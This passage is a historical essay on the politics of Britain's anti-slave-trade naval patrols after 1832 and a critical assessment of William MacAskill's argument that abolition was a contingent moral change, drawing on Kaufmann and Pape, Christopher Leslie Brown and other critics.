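The Reform Act of 1832 gave many middle-class townsmen the vote. Only one man in seven could vote even then, but about 21% of voters were Dissenters. Anti-slavery societies asked candidates to pledge themselves to emancipation and published lists of who had and who had not. Between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won seats. In Jamaica, planters' militias had responded to the slave revolt of 1831 by burning Baptist and Methodist churches, which must have helped the abolitionists. The new Whig government still delayed until Buxton threatened to introduce his own bill. In May 1833 abolitionists delivered petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, and Parliament passed emancipation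 that summer. The government's majority was so large that Dissenters did not hold the balance of power, but it owed them for helping to elect it.

After 1835 the parties were more evenly matched. In elections from then until 1857, the gap between their vote shares ranged from 4 to 16 points, always less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that governments of either party found it safer to keep suppressing the slave trade than to stop. But where Dissenters' votes can be identified in 1830 and 1832, between 70% and 97% went to the Whigs, and a group that loyal could not easily threaten to switch parties. It could still stay at home on election day or put pressure on its own party's MPs.

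### Sugar in 1841 and 1846

In 1841 Lord Melbourne's Whig government proposed to cut the duties that discriminated against foreign grain, timber and sugar. Abolitionists objected that the cheaper foreign sugar would be slave-grown, and that buying it would lead to more captives being shipped to Cuba and Brazil. Many of them opposed the government even though they believed in free trade. The Conservative leader, Robert Peel, took up their argument, thirty-three Whig MPs deserted the government, and it fell.

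Kaufmann and Pape treat this as proof that the movement was still powerful. It is good evidence, but abolitionists were not the only opponents of the budget. West Indian planters wanted to keep the sugar duties for their own profit, and Conservative landowners wanted to keep the duty on grain. Objecting to slave-grown sugar gave both groups a more creditable reason to vote against the budget.

In 1846 the abolitionists failed to stop Lord John Russell's new Whig government from equalising the sugar duties, because this time the public campaign for free trade and cheap food was too strong. By Kaufmann and Pape's account, it was the only time after 1835 that a mass movement mobilised against an abolitionist demand. The Dissenters' influence therefore depended a good deal on nobody organising against them. Sugar duties affected every household, whereas the squadron cost so little that few voters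 would have noticed its absence.

Kaufmann and Pape find that religious conviction created the demand for action against slavery, and that the balance of power in domestic politics determined when that demand succeeded. They give more weight to politics, and judge that without favourable political circumstances the state would almost certainly never have paid so much.

People who argue about Britain's motives today tend to stress one part of the explanation and neglect the other. Biggar stresses religion, but he then has to explain why the same faith achieved so little between 1793 and 1805 and lost in 1846, and why churches in the American South defended slavery. Tombs, who agrees with him that slavery was still profitable, doubts that religious feeling explains the change. Lester stresses self-interest, and politicians certainly had some. But a politician could gain by opposing the slave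 trade only because many voters cared about it, and most of those voters stood to lose money.

### The vote of 19 March 1850

The patrols came closest to ending in 1850, when William Hutt, a free-trade MP, moved that Britain should negotiate a release from the treaties that required it to station warships off the African coast. The Commons rejected the motion by 232 votes to 154, so it would have passed if forty of its opponents had changed sides.

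The squadron's poor results, the deaths of its sailors and the quarrels it caused abroad gave Hutt's side a strong practical case. Hutt had asked the Commons in 1845 how Britons would feel if American or Russian warships had chased and burned British smugglers. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, supported the motion and said it was not one government's business to correct another nation's morals.

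Supporters of the squadron answered that withdrawal would let the trade grow further and would disgrace Britain in front of the countries it had spent decades pressing. Russell also told the House that if Britain gave up this work, it could no longer expect God's blessings. Although he was a duke's son and not a Dissenter, he was making the same argument as the Quaker pamphlet of 1783.

Russell did not rely on it alone. He made the vote a matter of confidence, so his government would resign if it lost. Lambert notes that the Liberals, as the Whigs and their allies were coming to be called, were split over the patrol, and the threat was plainly meant for them. A Liberal who thought the squadron useless now had to choose between voting against it and keeping his party in office. A Conservative who approved of the squadron, meanwhile, could vote against it to bring Russell down. The result of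 232 to 154 therefore doesn't show how many members believed in the patrols, and a free vote might have gone either way.

Russell's threat is ambiguous evidence. He may have been sincere, or he may have feared the Dissenters or thought that no government could survive having its foreign policy overturned in this way. Historians also disagree about how strong abolitionism still was. Some think the organised movement had largely collapsed after 1840 through infighting and public fatigue. Kaufmann and Pape call that exaggerated, but their best evidence is from 1841. For 1850, they give prestige some of the credit, and it probably deserves more.

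*The long campaign* (Gwee and Tan, 2025) uses new archival evidence on the patrols and analyses the parliamentary votes on ending them. Tan has posted the replication files. According to Marginal Revolution, the paper finds that ideology was the dominant factor in support for the patrols. The blog's writer, who normally teaches students to look for interests behind political decisions, accepts this finding and takes ideology to mean principled opposition to the slave trade.

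The strength of this evidence depends on how Gwee and Tan measured ideology and how they accounted for Russell's threat, and Marginal Revolution explains neither. If they treated party as ideology, a Liberal who voted only to save the government would be counted as voting on principle. A measure independent of party politics, such as an MP's religion or his record on slavery when the government's survival was not at stake, would be far more convincing.

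The word "ideology" also covers more than hatred of slavery. Huzzey has shown that many critics of the squadron detested the slave trade but objected to using force against it. Gladstone's objection was a moral principle, and so was the free traders' belief that commerce would do more good than naval force. A statistical test could therefore show that beliefs divided the House without showing which beliefs divided it. The narrower conclusion, that material interest did not drive support for the patrols, is easier to accept, because by 1850 hardly any MPs represented people who made money from the patrols.

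## From one campaign to a claim about history: MacAskill's argument

MacAskill needs a good deal more than the finding that profit did not drive support for the patrols. In chapter 3 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that slavery ended largely because moral attitudes changed, and that they might easily not have. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Slavery and the slave trade were very profitable for Britain when Parliament ended them.
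2. Britain gave them up anyway, then paid to stop other countries' slave trading.
3. So economic interest does not explain what Britain did, and slavery was not dying of its own accord.
4. Changed moral attitudes did a significant part of the work.
5. Those attitudes could have failed to arise, to spread or to become law.
6. So people who change a society's values can change the long-run future.

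The first two steps are about Britain between 1807 and 1867, but the last two are about the much bigger question of whether slavery would still exist anywhere.

### What the cost figure is for

MacAskill writes that "enforcing abolition cost Britain almost 2 percent of its annual national income" over the sixty years of the campaign. He compares this with today's foreign aid budget, which is several times smaller. In the online end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, he credits the estimate to Kaufmann and Pape. But "enforcing" is the wrong word. Enforcement accounts for about 0.05% of national income, a small fraction of the share that goes to aid today, and most of the rest is trade that Britain gave up.

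MacAskill uses the figure against Eric Williams's decline thesis. If the slave trade had already been dying out, he reasons, Britain would not have needed to suppress it. This argument hardly depends on the figure, since it requires only that the trade was still thriving, and shipping records and slave prices show that it was.

The size of the effort matters more for his next point. MacAskill grants that Britain had some economic reason to stop rivals from selling cheaper slave-grown goods, but thinks the effort was too large to be worth it. If it cost 0.05% of national income, though, a fairly small gain could have covered it. The better reply to the economic explanation is that the planters who would have gained had almost no influence by the late 1830s. So the third step still holds, though the 2% figure does little to support it.

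The cost has no bearing on the fifth step. A high cost can show how firmly people held a conviction, but not how easily they might never have acquired it. A country that was always going to turn against slavery might still have spent heavily to fight it, and a very unlikely movement might have succeeded at little cost.

MacAskill does argue separately for contingency, but his estimate is looser than the chapter's dramatic tone suggests. In a note, he imagines rerunning history a hundred times up to today's level of technology. He thinks it more likely than not that between ten and ninety of those reruns would end with at least 1% of the world's people enslaved. Elsewhere in the notes, he cites a figure of 40.3 million people now in forced labour or forced marriage, about 0.5% of the world's population. That figure may include people outside his definition of slavery, but the 1% threshold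 is still only about twice as high. He estimates that the share was 10% to 20% in many past farming societies.

### How the movement began

MacAskill relies on Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, for the fifth step. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown asks why a movement against the slave trade appeared in Britain in the 1780s and not earlier.

Disapproval of slavery was very old. Roman legal writers held that it was against nature but accepted it as a custom of nations. Before the eighteenth century, though, people who objected usually opposed the enslavement of particular groups. The Spanish court debated whether it could enslave the peoples it had conquered in the Americas, and Muslim reformers in West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christians. Brown knows of no earlier movement to end slavery everywhere. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation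 that MacAskill co-founded, that people usually go on living with things they think are wrong, and gave the example that he eats a lot of meat though he considers it indefensible. So for Brown, the organised movement is what needs explaining.

The campaign started with Quakers, who disliked violence and distrusted wealth, and who had no clergy with the power to silence dissenters. Where they lived mattered too. In Barbados, where the economy depended on slaves, Quakers quickly silenced the few who objected to slavery. Pennsylvania also had slaves, but its economy did not depend on them. Even there, the first aim was to keep the Quaker community pure. When American Quakers asked those in London to lobby Parliament against the slave trade, the Londoners were at first unwilling.

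During the American Revolution, Britons and colonists used slavery to discredit each other in a dispute about something else. Colonists resisting new taxes gained little by claiming the rights of Britons, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution. They appealed to natural rights instead, and Anthony Benezet, a Quaker pamphleteer, asked about the natural rights of the people they owned. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Brown says that neither side was proposing to free anyone. But if people could be blamed for slavery, they could also earn credit by opposing it, and this credit is the "moral capital" of his title.

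After Britain lost the American War of Independence, several groups found a use for antislavery. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, the historian Wyman-McCarthy mentions evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable and Quakers who wanted a firmer identity as a denomination. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, wanted to make his name. He was also the first to think there should be a national public campaign.

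Brown doubts any of this would have happened the same way if the American colonies had stayed British. The slaveholders of Virginia and Jamaica would have formed one lobby, and ministers who had just avoided a colonial war would have been reluctant to provoke one.

### Where Brown helps MacAskill, and where he doesn't

This is good support for the idea that the movement was a matter of luck, but Brown is more careful than the quotations in What We Owe The Future suggest. The book quotes him calling British anti-slavery "a historical accident", though MacAskill adds in a note that Brown later took back the word "accident". Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century had been very unlikely. He told the magazine Asterisk that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was not inevitable, but did not call it unlikely or highly contingent.

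MacAskill consistently treats the emergence of an abolitionist movement as the improbable part. He thinks that once the movement existed and each generation was fighting over the issue, some law against slavery became far more likely. This is a problem for anyone who uses the naval campaign as the main evidence, because the campaign came during the later, less improbable part.

Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the contingency of activists' choices. The sixth step of the argument requires that the outcome depended on those choices. Abolitionists did not bring about the American Revolution, so if the outcome depended entirely on that war, history could have gone differently without anyone being able to steer it. Brown does leave room for individuals. He regards Clarkson as essential to the movement that emerged, though he told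 Asterisk that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had a different kind of movement.

Brown's account fits least well with the contrast between values and interests. He insists that ideals were not enough and that change had to seem useful to important people. In his view, every abolitionist except Benezet had some other purpose that mattered at least as much as abolition. He doesn't think this made the others insincere. They wanted to end the slave trade, and they also wanted reputation, influence or a stronger church, much as politicians in the saintly logroll wanted legitimacy.

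MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that for most Britons, opposing slavery was "in some ways costless". A canvasser in Nottingham was asking people to condemn something that happened overseas and involved nobody they knew. This is hard to reconcile with a story of enormous sacrifice, unless one separates signing a petition, which was free, from the higher prices and lost trade that came later. But then the size of those later losses is little evidence of how much the signers cared.

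### Would slavery have ended anyway?

MacAskill gives good reasons to doubt that machines would have ended slavery sooner or later, a view many readers of the book have held. Sugar and cotton were slow to mechanise, and machine harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War. Enslaved people had also worked as domestic servants, and in ancient Greece as craftsmen, bankers and civil servants. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, so industry and forced labour can coexist. Brown adds that he can't think of a case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

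Cultural change is a more serious rival explanation. Eltis holds that once northwestern Europe had embraced individual liberty and free markets, opposition to slavery was very likely to follow. MacAskill accepts that independent abolitionist movements in several countries would be strong evidence for this, but he doesn't find any. The founder of France's abolitionist society had been to London and met Clarkson, and Napoleon undid France's 1794 ban within eight years. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill points to the Netherlands, in some sense the first modern economy, where anti-slavery petitions got almost no signatures.

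The Dutch comparison is probably MacAskill's best evidence of contingency, since the Netherlands was as commercial as Britain and also largely Protestant. It shows that a country could become modern without a popular movement against slavery, but not how long that would have lasted without Britain, because the Dutch did not free their colonial slaves until 1863, after decades of British example and pressure.

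Brown has since moved a little towards the cultural explanation. He told Asterisk that he now gives more weight to the Enlightenment, and to the new respect for strong feeling, than he did in *Moral Capital*. He also agreed with his 80,000 Hours interviewer that the long expansion of the vote in Western Europe helped to undermine slavery. Emancipation looks less like luck if it depended partly on a trend that was going to continue anyway.

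MacAskill concludes that both answers have merit. Slavery's end may have been very likely given the spread of liberalism, or it may have depended heavily on one campaign. He concedes that the question is hard because slavery was abolished in a single worldwide wave, so there is no second case to compare. Brown says the matter can't be proved or disproved. On this evidence, we can reject the claim that slavery was bound to end by 1900, but nobody can put a useful probability on its surviving to the present.

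### The people who were enslaved

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill's book discusses the eccentric Quaker Benjamin Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture or Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the revolution in Haiti. He says MacAskill credits the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war and payments to slave owners. The point about payments is unfair, since the book discusses the £20 million paid to slave owners. The rest of the criticism is largely right about the main text, although MacAskill says in the notes that the revolts in Haiti, Demerara and Jamaica all helped the British antislavery cause.

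In his defence, MacAskill says he was looking for the part of the story that is hard to explain. Enslaved people resisted in every slave society, for obvious reasons, so resistance alone can't explain why a mass movement arose among people who benefited from slavery, or why it arose in Britain. That is a fair answer to a question about where the British movement came from.

It is a poor answer to the question of whether slavery would have lasted, because anything that made slavery dangerous or expensive matters to that question, and the revolts did both. Haiti is also an exception to Brown's remark to Asterisk that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. The people of Haiti, then called Saint-Domingue, had won their freedom before Britain banned its slave trade. Enslaved people would have kept rebelling in any rerun of history, so slavery faced at least one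 threat that did not depend on Quakers.

It is hard to judge how much that threat mattered. Haiti's revolt was the only one to overthrow slavery permanently, and Brown thinks it hurt the cause of abolition in France by linking it with violence.

### Whose values?

The values that drove the British campaign were not very close to the impartial concern for everyone that MacAskill wants to encourage. Kaufmann and Pape trace them to English religious quarrels and fear of God's punishment. Brown adds that abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted, that nearly all of them expected freed people to keep working, and that most believed in racial inferiority. Opposing slavery also became part of British identity.

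None of this weakens the fourth step, which is only that moral attitudes mattered, since parochial values are still values. But it does affect the lesson for MacAskill, who hopes to persuade people to care about those who will live in the distant future. If Brown is right, concern for distant Africans spread partly because it let Britons feel superior to Americans and strengthened Quakers' sense of identity. A campaign for people who don't yet exist would have to offer its supporters something similar.

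*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, makes a similar complaint about MacAskill's treatment of Lay, the hero of his chapter. MacAskill relies on Marcus Rediker's biography, which presents Lay's hatred of slavery as part of a wider rejection of the values of the marketplace, but he leaves out that wider rejection. This is a good point, because later supporters mostly did not want the full set of values that inspired the early movement.

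The essay's charge that MacAskill misuses Robin Blackburn is weaker. It objects that MacAskill lists Blackburn among Williams's opponents, although Blackburn has called his own findings consistent with a strong version of "the Williams thesis". But Blackburn made that remark in a book about how New World slavery was built, and he was referring to Williams's thesis that slavery helped to pay for the Industrial Revolution. MacAskill's note, which quotes the historian David Brion Davis, is about Williams's other thesis, the decline thesis.

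### Decades or a million years

Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, tests the case against the book's own standards. MacAskill judges a change by its significance (how much better or worse it makes the world), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether, and for how long, it would have happened anyway). Plant finds no example in the book that convincingly meets all three. Many people seem to have reached the ideas behind women's rights and animal rights at around the same time, so he guesses that the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by decades. Even a generous estimate of 300 years, he says, is short by the standards of a book subtitled *A Million-Year View*.

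Brown partly answers the comparison with other movements by arguing that the women's rights movement grew directly out of the campaign against slavery. If so, it is not independent evidence that such ideas arise at a predictable time. But Plant's guess of decades matches the view of Michael Taylor, a historian MacAskill relies on, who thinks British emancipation could have come decades later than it did. In 1824, Thomas Buxton would reportedly have accepted a wait of seventy years.

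MacAskill argues that advanced AI could make the effects of a decades-long delay permanent. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will MacAskill*, an interview from 2022, he argues that better technology makes it easier for a ruling ideology to entrench itself, perhaps for good. If so, a delay of a century could have permanent effects if the technology arrived during that century. He asks what would have happened if Rome, where about a tenth of the people were slaves, had developed advanced AI, and he worries that digital minds will begin as property and stay that way. He puts the chance of values being locked in this century at more than 10%. The history of abolition can't confirm any of this, because nothing in it was ever locked in.

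### One extreme case

Kaufmann and Pape chose the British campaign because it was extreme, and they say it cannot show how far their theory generalises. That limit doesn't matter for some purposes, such as refuting the claim that states never act against their material interests. A single clear exception is enough for that, and a more extreme one is more convincing.

A claim that values shape history is about how often and how strongly they do so, and testing it requires ordinary cases and failed campaigns as well as one success. MacAskill chose the end of slavery as perhaps the most important moral change ever, so he selected it for its success. Brown's view that moral conviction usually leads to no action suggests how unrepresentative the case is. Someone starting a moral campaign today would probably achieve much less than Clarkson did.

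MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that most of the world's vegetarians live in India because of religious teachings thousands of years old, and that monogamy spread largely because Europeans became powerful and either exported it or were imitated. These examples are decent evidence that values can last and that cultures need not converge, but much weaker evidence that anyone chose the result, since nobody knows who first persuaded Indians to give up meat.

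An early draft of MacAskill's book also discussed statistical studies in which researchers claimed to detect the effects of events such as the slave trade centuries later. After other scholars criticised the methods, he commissioned a review of the main papers, lost confidence in the findings and cut them from the book.
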